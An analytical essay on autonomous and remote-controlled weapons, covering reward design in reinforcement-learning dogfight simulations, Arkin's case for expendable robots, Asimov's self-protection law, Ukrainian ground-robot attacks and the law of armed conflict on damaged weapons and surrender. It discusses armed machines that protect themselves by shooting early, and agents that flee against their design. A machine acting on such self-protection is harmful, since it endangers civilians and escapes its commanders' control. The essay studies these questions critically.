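In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained agents for simulated team dogfights. An agent in fight mode earned between 1 and 2 points for a kill. It lost 2 points if the enemy destroyed it, 2 if it destroyed a friendly aircraft and 5 if it flew out of the area. Trading one aircraft for another therefore never produced a net gain. The penalty for leaving the area was larger than the penalty for being shot down, and large enough that an agent that shot down two enemies and then left would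 still finish below zero.

The researchers trained a separate escape mode with the same penalties and no reward for kills, and a "commander" program that switched each aircraft between the two modes. The commander's reward was +1 for a kill and −1 for a loss, plus small bonuses for well-timed orders. Under those rewards, attacking is the better choice in the small example above, but under the fight mode's rewards it is better only if the kill is worth more than about 1.67 points. Two parts of one system can therefore place different values on the same aircraft. In 1,000 fights of three against three, the best commander won 63.7% and lost 16.2%, and it ordered an escape about 13% of the time.

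Aircraft sometimes fled even in fight mode. Selmonaj and colleagues call this a possible "fail case", because only the commander should order a retreat, and suggest that the agents had too little practice in lopsided fights. They also tried deducting points from the victim of friendly fire, not only the shooter. Friendly fire fell, but more fights ended in draws, and they kept the original reward because agents trained with it won more often. That choice is sensible if only wins matter, but poor for a robot covering its own infantry, where avoiding friendly fire matters too.

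In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Liu and Gao (2026) scored the team instead of the single aircraft. Two aircraft fought two others with long-range missiles for up to 15 minutes, and if time ran out, the side with more survivors won. A win earned 300 points after weighting (1,000 × 0.3), a loss −300 and a draw 0. At each step, the agents also received a small reward for pointing at a nearby enemy and a penalty that grew as an incoming missile got closer, up to 0.3 points after weighting.

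The reward includes no penalty for losing one aircraft, so a team that sacrifices one to destroy both enemies still gets the full reward for victory. A team with one aircraft left against two loses on time-out, so it gains nothing by breaking off, and any attack with some chance of success is better. The team that is ahead can win just by surviving until time runs out.

The win rate in training settled at about 90% after roughly 1,000 practice fights. In one fight that the paper describes in detail, the agents evaded missiles, then turned towards the enemy and fired at close range. The missile penalty probably encouraged them to evade first, but nobody trained a version without it for comparison.

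A reward function can also leave out attack. *BVR Gym*, a simulator that Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024) built at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, includes a task in which an F-16 only has to evade a missile. The agent receives a reward only at the end, equal to the smallest distance between the missile and the aircraft, or zero if the missile hit.

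Even this reward favours distance over survival. Suppose one manoeuvre makes the missile miss by 2 km every time, while another makes it miss by 5 km half the time and hit the aircraft otherwise. The risky manoeuvre averages 2.5 km, so training would favour it. The enemy aircraft in the same simulator follows hand-written rules that check for missiles to evade before checking whether to attack. That order puts survival first without requiring a numerical value for the aircraft.

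### When withdrawing earns nothing

Selmonaj and colleagues tried rewarding survival in escape mode by adding 0.1 points for every step an aircraft spent more than 13 km from the enemy and deducting 0.1 for every step closer than 6 km. The agents survived for less time than under the original penalties alone. Twenty steps at a safe distance earned 2 points, enough to cancel the penalty for being shot down, and a practice fight could last 300 steps. Agents did even worse when they got the bonus only for keeping both distance and high speed, because fast aircraft flew out of the area more often.

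Other reward functions leave out the trip home. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) simulated an unarmed reconnaissance drone that had to reach a target area while five enemy drones patrolled nearby. The drone earned points for getting closer to the target and a large bonus for arriving. It lost points for moving away, coming within the enemy's detection range, staying under attack too long and leaving the mission area.

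Returning to the start therefore earned nothing, because the deductions for the flight back cancelled out the points for the flight out, leaving only the penalties collected on the way. Evasion could still raise the score. In one run, the drone went around two approaching enemies, waited for them to leave and then continued to the target. But bringing the drone home scored no better than circling away from enemies until time ran out. Obeying a stop order likewise earns nothing unless the designers award points for it.

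Fu and Yang's full system got a drone to its target in 88% of 50 test runs, compared with 64% for a standard learning method. It divided the work among three agents. One agent's reward function ignored threats so that it would find the shortest route. The system handed control to whichever agent gave an action the largest estimated advantage. The agent that ignored threats was meant to fly only when no enemy was in sight, but no fixed rule prevented it from taking over at other times. The success rate counts only arrivals, so it does not show whether turning back would ever have been better.

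The discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, also discourages withdrawal. In the AlphaDogfight entry, each step into the future reduced a reward by 1%, and the shooters took 50 steps a second. A hit five seconds away counted for about 8% of an immediate one, and a hit ten seconds away for less than 1%. That may suit a gun fight that lasts a few minutes, but the benefit of withdrawing is a machine that can fight again tomorrow. With this discount, that benefit is practically zero even if the designers reward it.

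### Damage the agent has never met

The simulators leave out most of what a damaged machine has to deal with. In the team dogfights of Selmonaj and colleagues, a cannon burst either destroys an aircraft or has no effect, and in the 2026 missile fights any hit destroys its target. An agent trained in these simulators never flies a damaged aircraft, so it gets no practice in deciding whether to fight on, withdraw or shut down when damaged.

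The AlphaDogfight simulator represented partial damage only as a falling health score. The rules that Pope and colleagues describe don't make a damaged aircraft turn more slowly or reduce its sensing, and the simulator gave every agent exact data on both aircraft. Fights often ended within moments of the first hit, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health when training the shooters, to give them more practice in firing positions. This also meant that the shooters practised in aircraft that could absorb far more hits than the ones they would fly in the competition.

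An agent trained without damaged states can make bad decisions even if its reward function is sound. In the small example, the agent with a penalty of 1 should break off after the hit. If it has trained only while intact, it may attack as if the old odds still held, for an average score of −0.4 instead of the +0.1 it would get at those odds. It could also do something else, because training never corrected its behaviour in the damaged state.

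Changes much smaller than those caused by damage can decide a fight. Pope and colleagues found that the same software's outputs differed by about a millionth between graphics processors. Over thousands of steps, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss, and the team had to cut off the extra decimal places. The software did not necessarily fight worse on average on the other processor, but a jammed rudder changes an aircraft's response by far more than a millionth, and nearly always for the worse.

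Engineers can train for some of this by randomly varying the simulated machine and its sensors between practice fights. Pope and colleagues listed that as future work, along with incomplete information about the enemy. An agent for the river crossing would need practice with every combination of a dragging track, a dead camera and a radio that cuts out. Movement, sensing, target identification, weapon control, communication and self-measurement would give 64 combinations even if each could only work or fail. Most real damage is partial, so there would be more to cover.

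## The moral case for machines that do not protect themselves

A reward function can leave out the loss of the agent's own aircraft, and a commander can set the system cost of a ground robot close to zero. This could make a machine more careful with civilians than a frightened soldier is. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for this view in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He was writing about future autonomous weapons, but his argument about survival also applies to remote-controlled ones, because an operator 10 km from the gun has little reason to fear the person in front of it.

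### Arkin's argument

A soldier who sees someone approaching but can't tell who it is may die if he waits to find out. Fear leads him to shoot early, and some of the people he shoots turn out to be civilians. A robot has no life to lose, and its designers need not make survival its main aim, or an aim at all. It can hold its fire until it has identified the person. If the person turns out to be an attacker, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier. Arkin adds that a commander can sacrifice the robot without reservation.

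A small calculation shows how much the fear of loss could matter. Let p be the probability that the approaching figure is an attacker, L the loss if the guard waits and an attacker strikes, and H the harm if the guard shoots a civilian. If a shot always stops an attacker, shooting has the lower expected cost when p is above H/(H + L). For a soldier who counts his own life and the civilian's equally, at 100 each, that point comes at 50%. For a robot worth 1 on the same scale, it comes at 99%. (The formula describes the pressure on the guard. It is not a rule for when anyone may shoot.)

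The difference disappears if something else depends on the robot's survival. Suppose it guards a post whose loss the commander also counts as 100. L is then 101, and the point at which shooting looks better falls back to about 50%. Trained software can behave the same way if its designers reward the task heavily, even when they put no value on the machine itself.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report it. This is better evidence about anger than about fear, because soldiers don't do these things to save their own lives. None of the findings Arkin lists measures how often soldiers fired too early because they were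 afraid. Fear plausibly leads soldiers to kill many civilians, but the survey doesn't show how many.

Keeping operators safe can also cause problems. The crews of Predator and Reaper drones already work far out of the enemy's reach, yet Arkin cites documented abuses involving those aircraft. He also worries that distance leads to "numbed killing", in which operators lose their sense that the targets are people. He proposes building restraint into the machine's software, so that it does not depend on human fear or detachment. He calls that work very preliminary and lists telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. He expects such machines to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly.

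Waiting improves identification only if the machine gets new information in the meantime. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) points out that it may be extremely hard for a computer to tell an unconscious, badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. People can often tell the two apart from context, which a longer look may not give a machine. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood notes that a robot can move closer when it can't identify a target with confidence. A robot with a broken track can't do this, and one with a damaged camera may have no clearer an image after ten minutes. Such damage makes it harder for the robot to determine whether it should hold its fire, even though its ability to do so is unaffected.

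### Asimov's third law

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out a different view of self-protection in his three laws of robotics, which he first stated in full in the 1942 story "Runaround". The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

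Arkin would drop Asimov's third law, which requires a robot to protect itself, or make it very weak. This changes less than it seems to when a human has given an order, since Asimov's robots would also obey an order that led to their destruction. But if nobody has given an order and no human is in danger, Asimov's robot moves out of harm's way, while Arkin's may stay where it is.

Asimov's third law, which tells a robot to protect itself, becomes much more dangerous once the robot has a gun. His first law forbids robots to hurt anyone, so self-protection can only make them run or hide. If a designer makes an exception to the first law for enemy soldiers, self-protection also becomes a reason to shoot anyone who might be one. Arkin's proposal removes that reason by not requiring the robot to protect itself.

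"Runaround" is also about a machine that its owners consider too expensive to lose, a robot called Speedy in which the manufacturer has strengthened the third law. Two men on Mercury casually tell Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous for it. The order draws it towards the pool and the danger drives it back, so it circles at the distance where the two balance, while the men run out of time. An armed robot could get stuck in much the same way. If its software recalculates every second and the expected losses from continuing and aborting are almost equal, small changes in the estimates could send it back and forth under fire.

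### Holding fire and pressing an attack

A robot has no life to lose, so it can take the risk of holding its fire or of pressing an attack. Arkin lists both under the ability to "act conservatively", but only holding fire is conservative. A robot that waits for better identification should shoot fewer of the wrong people. But a commander with robots to spare can order attacks that would be too deadly for soldiers to carry out. Pressing an attack at the machine's own risk may therefore increase the violence, even if every target is lawful.

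In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade sent four remote-controlled robots, each carrying 30 kg of explosives, against a Russian position, according to its statement in The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*. Its infantry had already stormed the position twice and failed, with loss of life. The first robot blew up the entrance. The second drove up to the bunker and stopped, and the soldiers inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports that two Russians came out.

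The first robot continued an attack in which soldiers had already died. The second is closer to Arkin's patient machine, since its operators could leave it at the door without risking anyone on their own side. But 30 kg of explosives at the door is also a threat, and the brigade didn't explain why the robot stopped. The operators may have been showing restraint, or they may have been choosing when to detonate the explosives.

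A waiting machine sometimes has to drive closer to get a better look. The people it approaches can't know that it is only observing them. They may shoot at it or run, and either reaction could make a civilian appear hostile.

Soldiers' reluctance to kill may also limit violence. Arkin cites US Army interviews with 400 men from the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance to. Historians dispute those figures. If the figures are even partly right, an autonomous weapon system without fear would also lack a hesitation that has spared many lives. The operator of a remote-controlled weapon may still hesitate, though distance probably makes it easier to fire without hesitating.

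After heavy drones dropped ground robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines, Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that it could now save more of its infantry "while more enemy personnel and resources are destroyed", as TechRadar's *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (2026) reports. An army defending its country has good reason to want both, but neither is the benefit that Arkin promises to civilians, and his argument about patience does not support using robots in an assault.

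At the river crossing, the operator can hold fire on the unidentified figures near the water, even if one of them may destroy the robot, because the robot is expendable. But the figures may also endanger the infantry on the far bank, and the robot's being expendable doesn't settle whether the operator should accept that risk.

### The assault by 28 robots

The largest reported use of expendable ground robots took place near Lyman in late October 2026, and most of the information about it comes from the Russian side. Yuri Podolyaka, a pro-Russian blogger, posted footage on 1 November. Four days later, according to Defence24, a Russian military channel said the Ukrainian 3rd Army Corps had sent 18 robots with two single-shot AT4 grenade launchers each, two robots with Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, and eight with explosive charges that would destroy the robot as well as the target.

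The channel said that Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots and that drones stopped them. Pro-Russian sources claimed that all 28 were destroyed. Russian sources in Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* said that the robots had no air cover, but Defence24 says it is unclear whether Ukrainian infantry and aerial drones were involved. It also says that the number of robots and the outcome are unconfirmed.

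The journalist David Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, is more confident. He calls the assault the largest confirmed attack of its kind and accepts that the Russians defeated it. But according to the Ukrainian translation of his article, the Russian video is a montage that doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to attack. A large robot assault probably took place and failed, but the exact losses are much less certain.

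The plan included the destruction of the eight robots with charges. The others could in principle have come back. But a robot with two single-shot launchers has nothing left to fire after two shots, so driving it home under drone attack saves only the vehicle. This may be why operators in the same sector blew up their robots in September after firing the launchers.

Axe argues that the defeat matters little because robots are cheap and the next 28 may get through. Some models cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars. At an assumed $25,000 each, 28 would cost $700,000 without their weapons. A former defence minister had said that Ukraine would receive 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, or 28 about every five hours.

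This policy treats machines as expendable. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the attack on the bunker, told Deccan Herald that it is "better to throw in metal than people". That makes good sense for an army short of infantry, and if soldiers had carried out the assault near Lyman, many of them would probably have died. Using machines also lets a commander repeat a failed attack after a few days, whereas the deaths of 28 soldiers might have made him reconsider the plan.

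### When the machine is worth protecting

Arkin's argument assumes that commanders will accept the loss of the machine. They may not if it costs tens of millions of dollars or is the only one they have. An army could then program a robot to shoot early to protect it, and civilians would be no safer than they are facing a nervous soldier. Wood accepts that losing an expensive machine is morally bad, since the money to replace it could have helped people elsewhere, and that keeping it out of enemy hands may also matter. But he argues that neither is worth more than a human life.

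Wood's reply is right about what commanders should do, but they may not do it. Cheap machines help because commanders have less reason to protect them. According to Deccan Herald, most Ukrainian ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy finds and destroys them. A commander who expects a robot to last only a day gives up little by risking it.

A better reason to protect a machine is that a person's life depends on it. In *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, a law essay published at the University of Edinburgh, Retter (2024) argues that future autonomous evacuation robots should carry small arms. The First Geneva Convention protects medics from attack but lets them carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients, because nobody can ask a medic to accept death in an unlawful attack. A robot has no interest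 in its own survival, and Retter admits that this seems to count against arming it.

She answers that the Convention also protects medics who aren't treating anyone and medical vehicles with nobody on board, because the wounded will need them later. By the same logic, a robot may defend itself for the sake of the next patient. The case is stronger when the robot already has a patient, who may be too badly hurt to fight back.

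Retter still uses Arkin's point about patience. The robot should need very strong evidence of an unlawful attack before using force, and it could wait until someone shoots at it. It should first try to communicate or use non-lethal means. It would also have to defend a wounded enemy against its own side, and it may not use force merely to avoid capture or inspection. Software would therefore have to distinguish a soldier who has come to kill the patient from one who has come to take him prisoner, which seems at least as hard as the identification problems Sparrow describes.

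Waiting to come under fire is riskier when the robot is carrying a patient, because the first shot may hit him. Retter suggests that the robot could place itself between the patient and the fire, but this works only if he is not already on board.

Armour may protect a patient better than a gun would. Adevărul describes a Ukrainian robot that travelled 64 km in November 2025 to fetch a badly wounded soldier who had been stuck in an occupied settlement for more than a month. A drone dropped a munition on the robot during the return trip, and its armoured capsule kept him safe. But one Ukrainian battalion reported that its evacuation robots had failed to reach the wounded in four out of five cases, according to The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield*. At that rate, a robot must survive long enough to make an average of five attempts for each patient it reaches, which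 weakens the case for killing someone to preserve the robot for future rescues.

The appeal to future patients needs firm limits, because almost any useful robot will help someone later. The designers of a robot that covers infantry could argue for letting it shoot early because it may save soldiers in the future. Retter's argument avoids this result because it applies only to medical robots under unlawful attack, whereas an enemy who fires at an ordinary armed robot is usually attacking a lawful target.

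### Whether cheap losses make war easier

Sparrow argues that robotic weapons, both remote-controlled and autonomous, make war more likely because a government can use force without its own soldiers being killed. Retter lists the same worry but sets it aside for evacuation robots, which don't wage war. Arkin's article is mostly about how people behave in war, not why they start one. He could correctly reply, as Sparrow accepts, that the objection applies to many other long-distance weapons, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

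So far, the war in Ukraine gives only limited support to the objection that robots make wars easier to start and prolong. Robots help an outnumbered army keep fighting, but whether prolonging a war is bad depends on what would happen if the defenders stopped. Robots also can't yet prevent a country from losing soldiers. Deccan Herald notes that troops must still move in to hold a trench after machines have cleared it, and Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* finds that robots are not replacing infantry, so a government that started a war expecting to lose only machines would be making a serious mistake.

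The objection is more convincing for single attacks than for whole wars. A member of Zinkevych's company, NC13, told AFP in April 2026 that the company had carried out more than 100 robot attacks, according to The Straits Times. A full assault used five or six exploding robots at once, plus others carrying guns. The company probably would not have ordered all of those attacks if infantry had had to make them.

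Claims about the lives robots save have the same problem. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's statement that ground robots had completed 22,000 missions in three months and that lives "were saved more than 22,000 times". This would be correct only if, without robots, every mission would still have gone ahead and a soldier would have died on each one. Most soldiers who carry supplies survive the trip, and some of the missions would never have taken place without robots. The real number of lives saved is probably large but must be well below 22,000.

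### Respect and necessity

Some people also feel that it is wrong for one side to risk its soldiers while the other risks only machines. Sparrow's argument about respect concerns a different question, which is who chooses the target. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that we must treat people as persons in whatever we do to them, even in war. An attacker must at least consider whether it is permissible to kill the person in front of him. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon system picks a target, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

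He then raises a good objection to his own argument, which is that the robot may be only a tool of the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 km away doesn't know whom it will kill either, and few people think this alone makes the missile an illegitimate weapon.

Sparrow falls back on social convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt. He thinks most people see killing by robot in a similar way, as treating the enemy "like vermin", and cites a survey that found strong public hostility to it. He concedes that this makes the case against autonomous weapons weaker than their critics would like, because conventions change and people may get used to such weapons as they become common.

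However strong the argument is, it doesn't apply to a Droid whose operator chooses each target, even if the operator is in no danger. It would apply to an autonomous weapon system even if the system fought beside soldiers risking their lives. Anyone who objects to one-sided risk itself would also have to object to long-range artillery firing at an enemy who can't fire back.

Wood objects to lethal autonomous weapons on the ground of necessity. He assumes for the sake of argument that robots can wait, move closer and aim better than any soldier. Such a robot could usually put an enemy out of action without killing him, for example by shooting him in the leg. Killing him would then cause unnecessary suffering, so designers should not make autonomous weapons lethal. If a situation did require a death, the robot could pass the decision to a person.

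This uses Arkin's case for patience as an argument against lethal machines, but it depends on disabling fire being about as effective as lethal fire. Wood admits that if disabling fire is less effective, necessity no longer rules out lethal robots, though he says states would have to show this before deploying them. A man with a wounded leg may still be able to shoot. That risk may be acceptable for the robot, but not always for the infantry behind it. Today's weapons are also poorly suited to disabling people, since a 12.7 mm bullet in the leg can easily kill and a robot full of explosives can't aim for the leg.

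### Whether a machine can sacrifice itself

Arkin writes of using robots in a "self-sacrificing manner", but the phrase fits them badly. People who sacrifice themselves give up something that matters to them, as a soldier may give up his life by staying at his post so that others can escape. Unless machines turn out to have interests of their own, a robot that blows up at a bunker door loses nothing that matters to it. Wood is more careful and puts quotation marks around the robot's "life" and "killed".

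Saying that the robot sacrificed itself leaves out the people who made the decision and the people who bear the loss. Either an operator set off the charge or a designer wrote the rule that triggered it. Someone paid for the robot, and the unit will have one fewer tomorrow, when a wounded soldier may need one.

"Expended" is plainer than "sacrificed" and more useful after a failed attack. If a commander reports that 28 robots sacrificed themselves, the loss sounds noble whatever it achieved. His superiors are more likely to ask what the attack achieved if he reports that he expended 28 robots.

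## When damage makes further attack unlawful

The law of armed conflict has no special rules for damaged weapons. It regulates attacks and the people who make them, so only a person, such as an operator or commander who keeps using a robot after it is hit, can break the law. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty and the United States is not, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, note that most of its rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect customary law, which binds all states.

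### The rules on attack

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". An operator who fires a robot's gun to hold a road junction is therefore making an attack, and several rules apply:

- Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction. The parties must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and direct their operations only against military objectives.
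- Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at one, and attacks with a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires.
- Article 57(2)(a) requires precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. They may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
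- Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Article 41 also forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, meaning anyone who has surrendered, is in the enemy's power, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness.

Because of the duty to cancel or suspend, an attack can become unlawful after it has begun. If a robot's use was lawful only because the operator could see who was in front of the gun, losing the camera may oblige the operator to stop firing, even if the target and the orders have not changed.

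### Which damage matters

Article 57(2)(b) concerns the target and the expected harm, not the condition of the attacking machine, so a broken part matters only if it affects what the attackers can know or control.

| What the robot has lost | Effect on further attack |
|---|---|
| Movement | Usually none, unless the robot has to move closer to identify people |
| Sensing | The operator must not fire into areas that no other source covers |
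| Target identification | Fire must stop unless something else, such as a drone overhead, can identify the target |
| Weapon control | The operator may fire only where stray rounds would not cause excessive civilian harm, and must not restart a gun that will not stop |
| Communication | A remote-controlled weapon cannot fire; an autonomous weapon system may continue an attack that nobody can suspend |
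| Ability to measure damage | The operator may not find out that the attack should stop |

How much a fault matters can depend on where the weapon is used. A gun mount that is one degree out of line puts a round less than 2 metres off at 100 metres, but about 17 metres off at 1 km. An operator who has measured the error can correct for it. If the operator has not measured it and fires at long range towards a position beside occupied houses, they may be using a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

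The effect of faulty target identification depends even more on the surroundings. Suppose an intact autonomous weapon system labels 95% of enemy soldiers and 1% of civilians as soldiers, and a cracked lens changes these figures to 70% and 20%. (The numbers are invented.) Among 98 soldiers and 2 civilians in a trench line, the damaged machine would label about 69 people as soldiers, probably none of them civilians. In a village with 10 soldiers and 90 civilians, it would label 25 people as soldiers, 18 of them civilians. The law sets no percentage at which fire must stop, but Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and in the village almost every label would be in doubt.

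The law is harder to apply when a robot's sensors wrongly report that it is working properly. Under the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, military lawyers judge commanders only on the information reasonably available at the time. An operator who has no sign of a fault has probably not broken the law by firing. But an operator who has just watched a shell land beside the robot has reason to suspect damage. Comparing the robot's picture with the view from a drone may take only seconds, and skipping that check would be hard to defend as doing everything feasible.

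### Wood and his critics

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that even intact machines cannot satisfy the principle of distinction. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that such weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that this argument confuses weapons with attacks. A grenade can't distinguish between people, and the law places that duty on the soldier, who may throw it only where that is lawful.

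Wood points out that most autonomous weapons in use or development attack equipment, such as tanks or missiles, which software can recognise fairly easily. Where fighters wear no uniform, a machine could hold its fire until someone points a weapon at people it has to protect. Commanders would have to know which mistakes each system is prone to and keep it away from places where those mistakes would be unlawful.

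Wood's main example is a command centre in a city, with 5 to 10 civilians among the staff. He assumes that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and probably 3 to 5 civilians, because its software can mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the attacker must use the drone because it causes less harm.

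A critic could object that the bomb kills the cleaner because he is nearby, whereas the drone picks him out and shoots him. Wood replies that the human attacker directs both weapons at the command centre. In his view, the drone makes no choices and so makes no attack of its own; after launch it only carries out a process, much like a shell in flight.

The comparison with a shell is less convincing once the drone is damaged. Suppose a splinter breaks the drone's camera on the way in, so that it will probably shoot at anything that moves, including the few dozen workers in the office building next door. Its controllers may still be able to call it back, which nobody can do with a shell. If they learn of the damage in time, Article 57(2)(b) requires them to do so. That duty makes sense only if the attack is still going on after launch. Wood discusses at length the duties that apply before launch,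 but not this one.

Damage also undermines the condition on which Wood's whole argument rests, that a machine functions reliably enough for a commander to predict its mistakes. A commander may know from tests that a drone confuses mops with rifles, but if its lens cracks, probably nobody has tested it with that particular crack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that difficulty in predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons makes it harder to comply with the law, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Wood is more persuasive than his critics about an intact anti-tank weapon in open country, but they are more persuasive about a damaged weapon that chooses human targets.

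In a footnote, Wood allows one exception to the duty to choose the less harmful weapon. If the army needs the drone intact for a later mission, overriding military considerations might permit the bomb instead. The machine's value would then count in the decision again, and in his example up to 7 more civilians could die as a result. The exception might be defensible for the only drone that can do some vital task, but it would be very hard to defend for an expendable one.

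### Soldiers who cannot harm the machine

Wood once defended a much wider protection for soldiers. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood (2021) argued that soldiers who are powerless against a machine are already hors de combat (out of the fight), even if healthy, armed and unwilling to surrender. Article 41 protects a person who is "in the power of an adverse Party", and according to the ICRC's official commentary, a defenceless adversary is hors de combat whether or not he has laid down his arms.

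Umbrello and Wood imagine a column of tanks in the Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in the desert. The Iraqis have only rifles, which can't hurt a tank, and they can't call for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that the tank crews may drive on, disarm the Iraqis or take them prisoner, but may not simply kill them. The Iraqis lose this protection if they refuse an order to throw down their rifles.

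If foot soldiers are travelling with the tanks, the Iraqis are even more outmatched, but they may be attacked because they can now kill someone. Similarly, an armed drone flying alone over riflemen in the hills should not attack them, but it may do so if it is protecting troops on the ground. Each machine therefore needs its own standard for when it may attack, based on its armour, its mission and who is with it. Umbrello and Wood conclude that commanders must be able to change that standard quickly.

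On this view, damage to the machine changes the legal status of the people around it. Suppose a heavily armoured robot, operating alone, meets riflemen who can't hurt it. A mine then blows off a panel and exposes its battery. The riflemen can now disable the robot with a few shots, so it may fire at them, although they have done nothing new. If the explosion also damaged its camera, the robot could lawfully shoot more people but would be less able to identify them.

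The protection would also be easily lost in practice. Umbrello and Wood say their argument fails if there is any doubt that the soldiers are powerless. A robot that has just been hit can rarely determine for certain what its armour will still stop, so nearly any damage would end the protection. Civilians, by contrast, are protected when their status is in doubt.

The argument is weak as a reading of current law. Armies routinely attack soldiers who can't hit back, with artillery for example, and Schmitt and Thurnher write that the law of armed conflict has never been about ensuring a "fair fight". Umbrello and Wood raise the case of a troop train far from the front, which an enemy may lawfully bomb, and concede that they have no direct response. In his later 2026 article, Wood rejects the commentary's position as arguably incorrect, because an enemy whom nobody has captured or incapacitated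 can still choose to fight, even unarmed. The argument works better as a moral one, because killing people who can't affect the outcome achieves almost nothing, and there is even less reason for a robot to do it when it has no life to protect.

### Surrender between launch and impact

The law is much clearer about soldiers who surrender, but a machine still has to recognise that they have. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that recognising surrender is harder than recognising a soldier, because the machine must also recognise what the soldier is doing. The signals also vary. A tank crew reverses the turret, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle, while a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. An enemy can also fake surrender, so the machine may have to judge whether a signal is sincere.

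Sparrow describes three possible standards for how well a machine should recognise surrender, but does not choose between them: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Wood thinks the task is easier, because Article 41 protects only people who "clearly" express an intention to surrender, so the machine needs to recognise only signs such as raised hands and dropped weapons. He says that machines can already do this reliably. But one of his examples is a South Korean sentry gun that is only claimed to recognise surrender, and even a sound test of an intact gun would be little guide to how well one with a cracked lens would work.

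Wood does think an autonomous weapon system arguably needs at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, because a weapon certain to kill every enemy combatant would breach the ban on refusing quarter. Without such a means, commanders must use the system in a way that avoids the problem, such as for a single strike. A robot sent to clear a trench on the basis that it can recognise raised hands should stop firing if damage takes away its only means of doing so.

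For machines that can't recognise surrender reliably, Sparrow distinguishes between a "tight leash" and a "long leash". On a tight leash, the interval between launch and impact is short and a person has just looked at the possible targets. Some torpedoes, by comparison, run for up to 40 minutes. If a ship surrenders after launch and the torpedo sinks it anyway, Sparrow calls this a tragedy but not a war crime, provided the ship was a lawful target when the crew fired.

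A machine on a long leash might be an underwater drone that hunts all military ships in a wide area, perhaps for months, without anyone checking whether a particular ship has surrendered. One possible defence is that the person who launches the drone accepts responsibility and keeps the overall risk low. Sparrow raises two objections to this defence but remains undecided. Attackers may owe reasonable precautions to each person they might kill, and keeping the overall risk low does not meet that duty. Sending a machine that can't recognise surrender may also amount to refusing quarter, depending on whether the law requires attackers to safeguard the chance to surrender or only forbids them to deny it on purpose.

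Damage can lengthen the time between a human's check of a target and the machine's attack on it. Suppose that soldiers send an autonomous robot against a trench that they can see 300 metres away, but it gets stuck in a crater for an hour before freeing itself. By then, the people in the trench may have surrendered or left. If the robot has also lost its link to the soldiers, nobody can tell it. A sensible design would make its permission to fire expire after a few minutes unless someone renewed it.

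Sparrow also considers ways to avoid the problem. One that would suit a damaged machine is to have it fire only at people who are themselves firing, which makes it unlikely to kill anyone who has surrendered. Sparrow objects that enemy troops would simply stop shooting whenever the robot came near, which would severely limit its military value. But if the robot's task is to protect infantry, stopping enemy fire would be almost as good as hitting the enemy. Another option is for every unit to carry a radio beacon that signals surrender. Sparrow doubts that every infantry unit would ever have one, and a robot with a broken receiver would not detect the signal.

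### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

The law already requires some weapons to become harmless automatically. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes to become harmless after missing their target.

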